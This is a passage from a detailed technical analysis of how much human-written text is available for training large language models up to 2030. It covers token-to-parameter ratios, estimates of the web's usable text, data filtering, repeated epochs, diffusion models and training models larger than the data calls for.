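| 240 | Nesov's estimate at 1:32 sparsity | 632 | 2,000 | 2,828 |

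Raising the ratio from 20 to 240 multiplies the tokens by about 3.5, while raising compute from 1e28 to 2e29 FLOP multiplies them by 4.5. Uncertainty about the ratio therefore matters nearly as much as uncertainty about the run's size. At the high hardware limit of 2e30 FLOP, the four ratios give about 2,600 to 8,900 trillion tokens.

The problem would arrive before 2030 if developers followed the highest ratio. Nesov calculated that a run of 4e27 FLOP, which he thought possible on 2026 hardware, would need 400 trillion tokens at 1:32 sparsity and 280 trillion at 1:8. A run of 5e28 FLOP at 1:32 would need 1,400 trillion.

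There is little reason to over-train the models in the sparse rows. At 1e28 FLOP and 240 tokens per active parameter, the model has only 2.6 trillion active parameters, so processing 1,000 trillion tokens in use would take 5.3e27 FLOP, about half as much as training. For the dense compute-optimal model, the same use took more than twice as much compute as training. Shrinking a model saves less when it already takes little compute to run, so multiplying the increases from sparsity and over-training would overstate the number of training tokens.

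### Extending the ratios to 1e28 FLOP

Abnar and colleagues' largest training budget was 1e21 FLOP, ten million times smaller than a 1e28 FLOP run, and they stopped at 3e20 FLOP for the sparsest models. The Llama 3 ratio applies to a run only about 250 times smaller than 1e28 FLOP, but it is for a dense model trained on a single dataset.

The loss formula shows why these gaps matter. In its simplest form, the best ratio changes with compute as

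r ∝ C^((α − β)/(α + β))

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated nearly equal exponents for model size and data, so the ratio of tokens to parameters changes little with scale. Sarkar and colleagues estimated a much smaller exponent for model size (about 0.10) than for data (about 0.21), so the ratio roughly halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Extending their full formula to 1e28 FLOP, at the sparsity of their 256-chip example, gives about 2 tokens per active parameter. The constants in *Parameters vs FLOPs* give less than 0.1.

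Ratios that low are hard to believe. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not determine the size exponent separately from the other constants, because other combinations fit almost equally well. A small change in the exponent hardly affects predictions near the measured runs but changes the ratio enormously when the formula is extrapolated seven orders of magnitude. The formula may still be good at ranking models for a cluster of 256 chips, which is what they built it for.

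The two dense optima that Nesov cites suggest instead that the optimal number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. It doubled from 20 to 40 while compute grew about sixtyfold, and at that rate it would reach about 100 at 1e28 FLOP. Multiplying by six for sparsity would give 600, and the run would use 1,000 trillion tokens. However, two results from different datasets are weak evidence for a trend, and in Abnar and colleagues' results the ratio for dense models falls from 46 to 20 as compute grows.

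It is also unclear whether sparsity would raise the ratio by the same amount at larger scales. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law, not the exponents. If so, the increase measured in small runs should roughly hold in larger ones. But developers may also choose sparser models as they scale up, which would raise the ratio further. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments, finds that the best share of active parameters shrinks as the total grows.

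A leading model in 2030 seems most likely to use between 40 and 240 training tokens per active parameter, because developers already favour sparse designs and Llama 3, which is not sparse, used about 40. That range implies about 260 to 630 trillion tokens at 1e28 FLOP and 1,200 to 2,800 trillion at 2e29. A ratio of 600 would require only 1.6 times as many tokens as the top of each range.

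## How much human-written text is available

A run of 1e28 FLOP would probably use 260 to 630 trillion tokens, which is close to the amount of text on all the web pages that search engines list. But much of that text is spam or copies, and developers cannot access some of the rest. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of what remains, an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock includes the benefit of training on the same text more than once, so the estimate rests on only about 100 trillion unique tokens.

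### From web pages to tokens

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the number of pages in Google's index from search results. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. They repeated this for 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Combining these middle values with the page count gives 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in each input and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The page count is the weakest input. Google's ordinary search page shows about half as many results as the programming interface they used, so relying on it would have roughly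 halved the estimate.

The same method gives an estimate of 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of public web pages that provides text for most open training datasets. The archive holds about 75 billion distinct web addresses, less than a third of the number of pages in Google's index.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated an upper bound from how much text people write, rather than how much search engines list. From platform statistics, they estimated that internet users uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled that figure by the number of users in each earlier year and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages behind logins.

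### Adjusting for quality and repetition

The 300 trillion figure comes from two adjustments to the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web, the first of which is for quality. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues relied on, a model did best when trained on a tenth of the crawled text, and adding the rest was no better than repeating the best tenth. They judged that 10 to 40 per cent of web text, not counting copies, is good enough to train on. A middle value of 20 per cent leaves about 100 trillion tokens.

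The second adjustment accounts for training on the same text more than once. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could make a dataset at most as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues capped this multiplier at five because the higher values would require a very inefficient training run. A multiplier of about three turns 100 trillion unique tokens into 300 trillion effective ones.

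Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, used slightly different factors in its 2024 forecast of training runs. It divided the stock by five for quality and multiplied it by five for repetition, which left the total at about 500 trillion tokens and also implies 100 trillion unique tokens. The 300 trillion and 500 trillion figures both already include repetition, so multiplying either by a number of epochs counts it twice.

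Training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing this growth with their estimate of the effective stock, Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest dataset to match the stock in 2028 (80 per cent interval: 2026 to 2032), when both would be about 400 trillion tokens.

The 2022 version of "Will we run out of data?" predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, because it counted only about 10 trillion tokens. The 2024 version's estimate was about thirty times larger because researchers had since found that carefully filtered web pages could outperform collections of books and papers, and that models could train on the same text several times without much harm. The estimate therefore depends at least as much on how well developers can use text as on how much people write.

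### From a crawl to a training set

*Olmo 3* documents how much web text one developer discarded at each step. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots collected up to the end of 2024:

| Step | Documents left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Extract text from web pages | 252.6 billion | – |
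| Apply rule-based filters and keep only English | 38.8 billion | 84.6% |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Remove near-copies | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Remove repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 1% of documents, 14% of text |
| Select documents for training | 3.15 billion | 67% |

Extraction strips out the code that controls a page's layout and behaviour. This code makes the typical page 10 to 20 times larger than its plain text. The rule-based filters drop pages from blocked spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or repeated phrases. The developers compared documents by their overlapping text to find near-copies, such as the same article on several sites with different headers, and kept the most recent version. They then deleted long passages that recurred across the collection. They sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics, scored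 them for quality and drew most heavily on those that scored highest.

Only about one document in 80 reached the training run, but this greatly overstates the loss of useful text. Common Crawl stores over 250 billion pages from 75 billion distinct addresses, or more than three copies of each on average, so repeat visits probably explain most of the exact copies. Villalobos and colleagues had already excluded these by counting each address once. The English-only rule was a choice, and it excluded the roughly 55 per cent of Common Crawl's pages that are in other languages. The last step also depended on how much text the run needed, which was only 6 trillion tokens.

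Before that last step, the developers had 8.1 trillion tokens of English web text. If other languages yielded text at the same rate, Common Crawl would provide about 18 trillion tokens. That is 14 per cent of its estimated 130 trillion, towards the lower end of the 10 to 40 per cent that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. The same share of the whole indexed web would be about 70 trillion tokens.

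Academic PDFs, code and other sources brought the full Olmo 3 collection to 9.3 trillion tokens. The final training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens repeats some of the scarcer material. For example, it uses 152 billion tokens of mathematical web pages from a pool of 34 billion.

Other open datasets are harder to compare because they treat copies differently. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, reports over 3.5 trillion words of English, or nearly 5 trillion tokens, from 99 snapshots after filtering and deduplication. FineWeb, a widely used English dataset, has 15 trillion tokens but would shrink to 3 or 4 trillion with full deduplication. It keeps copies because removing them all made models worse. DCLM-Pool has 240 trillion tokens, but it is the unfiltered text of every Common Crawl page collected before 2023, including repeat visits.

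Developers with plenty of compute may want to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on random samples of DCLM-Pool with models trained on the text that five standard filters kept from those samples. The filters helped at first, but after enough training the unfiltered text gave better results for models with at least 330 million parameters. One likely reason is that a filtered dataset is smaller, so a long run must repeat it more often. The samples had at most 10 billion tokens, so the result may not hold for runs thousands of times larger. If it does, the usable share of the web would be closer to 40 per cent than to 10, or higher.

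### A second estimate

The author of Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) added up the world's text source by source. These are the largest entries, with some smaller ones that are useful for training, and what stands between each and a developer:

| Source | Tokens | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality web pages | 60–160 trillion | Sites that refuse crawlers |
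| Every published book | 21 trillion | Copyright, and many books not scanned |
| Academic articles | 1 trillion | Paywalls |
| US federal court documents | 2.7 trillion | Fees of about $1 billion in total |
| Public code | 0.8 trillion | Few |
| Posts on X and Weibo | 49 trillion | Platform owners, uneven quality |
| Facebook posts | 140 trillion | Privacy, uneven quality |
| Stored instant messages | 650 trillion | Privacy |
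| Stored email | 1,200 trillion | Privacy |

Educating Silicon estimates that a developer might reach 100 to 200 trillion tokens by using text in all languages and some hard-to-collect sources, and treats this as an upper limit. The low end of that range matches the 100 trillion unique tokens that Villalobos and colleagues arrive at. The match is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because most of the total comes from the web estimate, which rests on what the author calls extremely crude reasoning.

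The estimates for the smaller sources are more reliable, and they show that no library or archive could replace the web. Every book ever published would add about 20 trillion tokens to a dataset of 100 trillion. Google has scanned 40 million books, or about 5 trillion tokens, and the largest unauthorised online libraries hold about 4 trillion.

### Text that developers cannot use

Most of the world's text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold roughly 760 trillion tokens and messaging apps more than 1,000 trillion. The messaging estimate may be too low, because they counted an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens. At their own ratio of 0.8 words per token, it would be about seven tokens.

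The estimate of 300 trillion tokens excludes private text because using it would violate people's privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Another reason is that rival companies hold separate parts of it, so no single developer could collect it all. Educating Silicon estimates that Gmail contains around 400 trillion tokens of text, more than enough for many training runs, but says no responsible company would train on private messages.

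Crawlers can also miss public text. Common Crawl stores only pages that anyone can open, so it probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*. It also misses most PDFs and pages that load their text only when a browser runs them. Filtering cannot recover a page that the crawler never fetched (Paris et al., 2026, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*). Large developers run their own crawlers and can collect more, but website owners can refuse them through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch. The Allen Institute's crawler for academic PDFs followed these files and stayed outside paywalls, but still collected 238 million documents, which yielded nearly 1 trillion tokens after filtering.

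Copyright affects the highest-quality text most. US law was still unsettled in 2024 on whether developers may train on published text without permission. Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total amount of text available, because most text belongs to individuals who would struggle to prove that a developer had used it and could rarely afford to sue. Newspapers and book publishers can afford to sue, but they can also license their text, as The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media had done with OpenAI.

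This argument is convincing for the number of tokens but less so for their value. Publishers with lawyers often publish edited, factual text, and they are well placed to block crawlers. Even so, if sites holding a third of the usable text shut developers out completely, a stock of 100 trillion tokens would fall to 67 trillion. Lowering the share of text that passes quality filtering from 40 per cent to 10 would reduce the stock much more, by three quarters.

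### Web pages written by models

Models write a growing part of the web, which makes new crawls a less reliable source of human text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that 24 per cent of crawlable pages contained text written or edited by a model in August 2026. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

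Pew Research Center found much less AI-written text than Visokay and colleagues did, at about 10 per cent of pages sampled in July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. Both teams used a detector called Open Pangram. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports what the detector flagged on English pages, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for text that detectors miss and for human text that they flag by mistake, and weighted their sample to match the crawl. Their estimate is probably the better guide, though it depends on detectors making similar errors on real web pages and on test data.

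The share is higher among new pages. Pew found signs of AI authorship on 35 per cent of pages dated after the release of ChatGPT. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite looked only at news articles, blog posts and listicles and found that about half of the new ones were written mainly by AI, a share that had held steady for more than a year.

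Machine-written text does not reduce the stock of human text that developers already have, because archives preserve the web as it was before 2022. It is also most common on sites where losing human text matters least. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses, but on only 11.6 per cent of pages from the most-linked ones. Machine-written text will mainly make new human text harder to identify, since a filter strict enough to catch most machine-written pages will also discard some written by people.

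### Growth to 2030

Villalobos and colleagues expected the indexed web to grow by 0 to 10 per cent a year. The number of internet users was rising by 2 to 4 per cent a year and pages were getting longer, but Google's index had stayed about the same size for a decade. Old pages may have been disappearing as fast as new ones appeared, or Google may have been limiting its index to save money.

Epoch AI's forecast used a growth rate of 7 per cent a year, which would increase the stock of human-written text by half between 2024 and 2030. That rate was meant to cover only human text, so machine-written pages would lower it only if people used models to produce what they once wrote themselves. If that halved the growth rate, the stock would increase by 23 per cent. In either case, the amount of usable text in 2030 depends less on this growth than on how strictly developers filter.

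### Low, middle and high figures for unique text

Three figures cover most of the plausible supply of unique tokens for one developer in 2030:

| Supply | Unique usable tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 trillion | Common Crawl in all languages, filtered like the Olmo 3 pool, plus about 10 trillion tokens of books, papers, code and court records |
| Middle | 100 trillion | A fifth of the indexed web, with growth to 2030 offset by blocking and copyright |
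| High | 300 trillion | Two fifths of the indexed web, plus growth of 50 per cent by 2030 |

The middle figure has the most support. If processing removed the same share of text from the indexed web as it did from Olmo 3's data, 70 trillion tokens would remain today, or a little over 100 trillion with Epoch AI's growth rate. The low figure is only about twice the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and a leading developer would have so little text only if its own crawlers found little that Common Crawl misses. The high figure requires looser filtering and nearly complete access to the public web. It happens to equal the 300 trillion effective tokens of Villalobos and colleagues, but their figure counts repeated use of about 100 trillion tokens, so the high figure describes three times as much text.

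## Training several times on the same text

A run of 1e28 FLOP would probably use 260 to 630 trillion tokens, well above the middle estimate of 100 trillion unique tokens. The simplest way to narrow the gap is to train on the same text more than once. Researchers call one full pass over a dataset an epoch.

A second pass helps because each batch changes the parameters only slightly, so a model usually still predicts a fact poorly after training on it once. With each pass, the remaining errors shrink and become more specific to the passage, such as an unusual name or a typing mistake. Memorising these details lowers the loss on the training text but doesn't help with new text, and after enough passes it makes predictions on new text worse. This is called overfitting, and researchers detect it by measuring the loss on text held out from training.

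### Four epochs cost little

The usual starting point is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023). They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. The longest runs processed 900 billion tokens, and some small models went through their data 1,500 times.

One set of experiments fixed the model size and the number of processed tokens, and varied how many of those tokens were unique. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion unique tokens had a held-out loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. In a similar test with a 4.2-billion-parameter model, average scores on 19 language tasks didn't change significantly up to about four passes, and then began to fall.

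A 0.5 per cent difference in loss is hard to distinguish from noise. For a loss between 2 and 3, it amounts to 0.010 to 0.015, whereas *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which reuses the published results, reports that runs with identical settings typically differed by 0.027.

### Counting effective tokens

Muennighoff and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

effective tokens = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

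U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. R* is a constant, estimated at about 15, that sets how quickly repeats lose value. The formula assumes that each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, about 6 per cent when R* is 15.

Four epochs of 100 trillion tokens have three repeats. The exponential e^(−3/15) is 0.819, so the bracket comes to 1 + 15 × 0.181 = 3.72, and the result is 372 trillion effective tokens. More epochs give the following:

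| Epochs | Processed tokens | Effective tokens | Value of the last pass compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 400 trillion | 372 trillion | 85% |
| 10 | 1,000 trillion | 777 trillion | 57% |
| 40 | 4,000 trillion | 1,489 trillion | 8% |

As R grows, the exponential approaches zero and the number of effective tokens approaches a limit of U(1 + R*), or 1,600 trillion. For a model of a given size, 40 epochs take ten times as much compute as four but provide only four times as many effective tokens.

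Even that is probably too favourable, because the formula cannot represent overfitting. In the formula, an extra pass may fail to help, but it never raises the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that it greatly underestimates the loss of runs that went wrong, such as some with 44 epochs whose loss started to rise partway through.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" found that computer code could make up as much as half of a training dataset without hurting performance on ordinary language. Doubling the data with code and then training for four epochs would give eight times as many tokens. Doubling the data this way won't work for a 2030-scale run, because the world has far too little public code.

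### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of filtered web text. They fitted the 2023 formula to their own runs and got an R* of 7.75. It rose to 14 when they used ten times the usual weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero throughout training and so discourages memorisation. They got 23.8 when they applied the same fitting procedure to most of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs.

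These differences in R* hardly matter for a few epochs. Training for four epochs is equivalent to having 3.5 times as many unique tokens if R* is 7.75, and 3.8 times as many if R* is 23.8. The gap is wider at ten epochs, where the multipliers are 6.3 and 8.5.

Lovelace and colleagues' more serious objection is that the formula has the wrong shape. With ordinary weight decay, it explained only 58 per cent of the variation in loss among their multi-epoch runs. They proposed counting repeated tokens as if they were fresh and adding a separate penalty for overfitting:

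L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with all processed tokens in the data term. The last term is the penalty, and P is a constant estimated from the runs. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, so for the same text and number of repeats, a larger model has a larger penalty. This version explained 95 per cent of the variation. A more flexible version with four constants explained over 99 per cent, and in that version each further pass adds a larger penalty than the one before. Strong weight decay reduced P by about 70 per cent.

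### Whether larger models tolerate fewer repeats

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the 2023 formula but let R* vary. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens, adding up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased ones. Their best fit was

R* = K(U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

where K is a constant. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and gives it ten times as much text, R* falls by a factor of 2.6. They concluded that four epochs is the right number only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that larger models should use fewer.

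For a model with 10 trillion parameters and 100 trillion unique tokens, their formula gives an R* of about 0.1, which means that repeating the text any number of times would add at most 10 per cent to the effective tokens. But such a model is about 17,000 times larger than any they trained. The formula's predictions of loss are also off by about 3.5 per cent on average for runs that repeat data, seven times the effect that Muennighoff and colleagues measured at four epochs, so it is weak evidence about small differences in the value of a repeat.

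Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, took a more direct approach. For models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, they first measured how the loss fell with fresh text. They then looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 per cent of a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about

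2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D/N is the number of processed tokens per parameter. That is 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10 epochs at 240. The corresponding multipliers are 3.3 and 5.5, because each epoch after the first adds half its tokens on average. Model size made little difference.

Qin and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with repeats losing value as the number of tokens per parameter rose. Chai and Xiong suspect the method, which calculated the value of repeats from a fitted loss formula. Small errors in such a formula can cause large errors in that value. When Chai and Xiong applied the method to their own runs, they found no consistent trend.

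They also showed why studies disagree about the effect of model size. When every model trained on the same 1 billion unique tokens, the number of epochs that gave the lowest loss fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The best number of epochs therefore depends mostly on the amount of unique text per parameter.

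This is fairly good news for 2030-scale runs, because a model with 10 trillion parameters and 100 trillion unique tokens has 10 unique tokens per parameter. That is much closer to the ratio of 8 for the 127-million-parameter model in the fixed-data experiment than to the ratio of 0.5 for the 2-billion-parameter model.

### Extending the formulas to 10 trillion parameters

The remaining problem is scale. Formulas that all fit small models reasonably well give very different answers for four epochs of 100 trillion tokens with a 10-trillion-parameter model:

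| Formula | Largest model in the study | Multiplier from four epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, R* of 15 | 8.7 billion parameters | 3.7 |
| The same formula with Lovelace and colleagues' R* of 7.75 | 1 billion | 3.5 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, four-constant penalty, strong weight decay | 1 billion | 2.4 |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 1.1 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, four-constant penalty, ordinary weight decay | 1 billion | Less than 1 |

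A multiplier below 1 means that four epochs would give a worse model than one. The estimates disagree mainly about whether repetition does less harm as runs grow. Fresh text brings less improvement at larger scales. With Lovelace and colleagues' constants for ordinary weight decay, going from 100 trillion to 400 trillion fresh tokens lowers the loss by only 0.002. In the 2023 formula, repetition removes a share of that improvement, so the harm shrinks too. In the simple penalty formula, the harm depends on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, which stays the same if both grow together. Three repeats would then add 0.007 to the loss, more than canceling the improvement. Chai and Xiong's estimate of the harm has the same property, so their multipliers may also be too high for very large models.

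The 8.7-billion-parameter test can't distinguish between the two formulas, because both predict an increase in loss of a few tenths of a per cent there. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm that their constants hold for the largest models. The extrapolation is also sensitive to training settings, since changing weight decay alone changes the prediction from serious harm to a multiplier of 2.4. The row with strong weight decay is the better guide, because a developer planning several epochs would choose the setting that works better.

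### Repeating some sources more than others

A developer can repeat some sources more than others, as DeepMind did when it trained Chinchilla. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. Most experiments mixed a small source, such as 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German, with enough English web text that none of it had to be repeated.

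The best number of passes over the small German source rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Fresh English text limited overfitting, so the models could make more use of the German. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached lower losses. In another experiment with two scarce sources, 35 passes over Wikipedia and 17 over a collection of scientific papers worked better than any mixture that gave both sources the same number of passes.

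These numbers apply to repeating one scarce source, not a whole dataset. Sedova and colleagues looked for the lowest loss on that source, and most of the text in each run was fresh. If a developer runs short of text of every kind, no unlimited source is left to supply the rest of the run, as the English web pages did in these experiments.

Under the 2023 formula, repeating some text more often than the rest reduces the number of effective tokens. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of books and other carefully edited text, and 90 trillion tokens of web pages. Fifteen passes over the edited text and about 2.8 over the web pages use 400 trillion processed tokens, the same as four passes over everything. With an R* of 15, they provide 342 trillion effective tokens instead of 372 trillion. The developer gains only if the edited text is better by enough to outweigh the loss of 30 trillion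 effective tokens.

The best number of passes also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on seven sources and found that repetition did more harm with the more predictable ones. After 16 epochs, the loss on code from GitHub had risen well above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen at all. The order of the passes matters too. Showing a model the same part of the data several times in a row was much worse than returning to it once per epoch.

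Developers can also filter less strictly so that they repeat less text. Sedova and colleagues compared different cut-offs for selecting high-quality web text. Early in training, the best 5 per cent gave the lowest loss. After about 5 billion tokens, the best 10 per cent gave a lower loss, because the model had seen the smaller selection too often. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the best 10 per cent and 2.80 with the best 1 per cent. For a developer with plenty of compute, moderately good text that the model hasn't seen can be more useful than another pass over the best text.

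### Diffusion models

Standard language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Masked diffusion models are trained on passages with a random share of the tokens hidden, and they predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Different tokens are hidden on each pass, so the same passage gives the model a new prediction task each time.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The datasets had 25 million to 100 million unique tokens, and the longest runs lasted 800 epochs. For diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for up to about 100 epochs. R* was around 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive ones. On 100 million tokens, the best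 autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500.

The drawback is compute. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive ones to reach the same loss in a single epoch. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated the point at which diffusion becomes the better choice:

log₁₀ U = 0.460 log₁₀ C − 1.050

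With 2e29 FLOP, the formula puts the crossover at about 2.7 trillion unique tokens, so diffusion would help only developers with less text than that. For 100 trillion tokens, the crossover comes at about 5e32 FLOP, or 2,600 times the upper reference point for 2030. The formula could be badly wrong at that scale, since 100 trillion tokens is a million times larger than the biggest dataset it is based on. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for diffusion to help a 2030-scale run with that much text. Diffusion looks more promising for specialised models in fields or languages with little text.

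Researchers also disagree about whether diffusion itself causes the gain. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of orders in which the model predicts tokens. Autoregressive models that they trained on 16 orderings of each passage came close to the diffusion models, while randomly hiding input tokens didn't help. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) instead attributes the gain to the random removal of tokens. It reports that autoregressive models can do as well or better when trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training.

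Like the evidence on weight decay, an experiment by Chai and Xiong suggests that ordinary models can tolerate more repetition with different training settings. They split words into tokens differently each time a passage came up. This removed most of the damage from repetition over 16 epochs, but raised the loss over four or fewer. Developers could therefore probably get some of the benefit of diffusion without all its drawbacks, but only if they planned many passes.

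### Copies already in the data

One objection to all these multipliers is that web text already repeats itself, so a single pass over the web covers much of its content several times. The objection is strong if the starting figure includes copies. One epoch of FineWeb, which keeps its copies, includes the average passage about four times, and four epochs would include it about 16 times. Multiplying FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens by 3.7 would therefore count some of the repetition twice.

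The estimate of 100 trillion unique tokens largely avoids this, because Villalobos and colleagues excluded copies when they estimated the usable share of the web. But removing copies doesn't remove the same news story in different words, and small experiments may miss some of this repetition. Suppose a page has one close counterpart on the web. A random 1 per cent sample that includes the page has only a 1 per cent chance of also including the counterpart, whereas a run on the whole web would include both. Extra passes are therefore likely to be worth somewhat less in a 2030-scale run than in experiments on small samples.

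Duplicate passages scattered through the training text may do little harm. Muennighoff and colleagues took 178 billion tokens of web text and removed every document that shared a passage of 100 characters with another, which left 21 billion tokens. A model trained on these for four epochs did no better on language tasks than one trained on 84 billion tokens without this filtering. Many copies of a small part of the data can do more harm. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a study by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating 0.1 per cent of the training data 100 times significantly degraded the model. Developers therefore have good reason to remove the most widely copied passages before they plan several epochs.

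### Cautious, middle and optimistic multipliers

Three multipliers cover most of the plausible range for text from which developers have already removed copies:

| Estimate | Multiplier | Epochs | Effective tokens from 100 trillion unique tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 200 trillion | A second pass nearly as good as fresh text |
| Middle | 3.5 | 4 | 350 trillion | The 2023 formula with an R* of about 8 |
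| Optimistic | 8 | 10 | 800 trillion | The 2023 formula with an R* of 15 to 24 |

The cautious multiplier relies on the best-supported result, that a second pass has high value, though it would still be too high under the most pessimistic extrapolations. The middle multiplier is slightly below the 3.7 that an R* of 15 gives, which allows for some undetected copies and for the lower R* in newer experiments. It is also close to the factor of about three in Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion effective tokens.

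The optimistic multiplier is above both the cap of five that Villalobos and colleagues set and the 5.5 that Chai and Xiong's results imply at 240 tokens per parameter. It would require training settings that control overfitting at a scale where nobody has published a test. It would also use extra compute, because the run would process 1,000 trillion tokens to get the benefit of 800 trillion. With the middle multiplier, the run would process 400 trillion tokens to get the benefit of 350 trillion, which is within the range that a run of 1e28 FLOP would use but far below the 1,200 to 2,800 trillion that a run of 2e29 FLOP would use.

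## Training a larger model than the data calls for

A developer who has run out of useful text can keep the number of tokens (D) fixed and spend the remaining compute on a model with more parameters (N). In the loss formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, this shrinks A/N^α but leaves B/D^β unchanged, so the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β however large the model becomes.

### A run of 1e29 FLOP with too little text

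With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a compute-optimal run of 1e29 FLOP trains a model with 35 trillion parameters on about 475 trillion tokens. Its loss is 0.0183 above E, of which the model's limited size and the limited data each cause about half. A developer with less text can put the same compute into a larger model:

| Fresh tokens | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss above E | Optimal run with the same loss | Optimal run matched by an infinitely large model |
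|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 475 trillion | 35 trillion | 14 | 0.0183 | 1e29 FLOP | 5.6e30 FLOP |
| 300 trillion | 56 trillion | 5.4 | 0.0185 | 9.3e28 FLOP | 2.2e30 FLOP |
| 200 trillion | 83 trillion | 2.4 | 0.0192 | 7.7e28 FLOP | 9.5e29 FLOP |
| 100 trillion | 167 trillion | 0.6 | 0.0212 | 4.3e28 FLOP | 2.3e29 FLOP |

With 300 trillion tokens, the run does as well as an optimal one with 7 per cent less compute, so a moderate shortage makes very little difference. With 100 trillion tokens, it does only as well as an optimal run with 57 per cent less compute. Doubling the compute to 2e29 FLOP without finding more text would raise the size of the equivalent optimal run from 4.3e28 to just 6e28 FLOP.

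A dataset of 100 trillion tokens is compute-optimal for a run of about 4e27 FLOP. No model trained on it once, however large, could reach a lower loss than an optimal run of 2.3e29 FLOP, the floor shown in the last column, which is 56 times larger. Under these constants the factor is 56 for every dataset, because the data term makes up 49 per cent of the loss above E in any optimal run, and cutting the whole loss above E to 49 per cent of its value takes 56 times as much compute.

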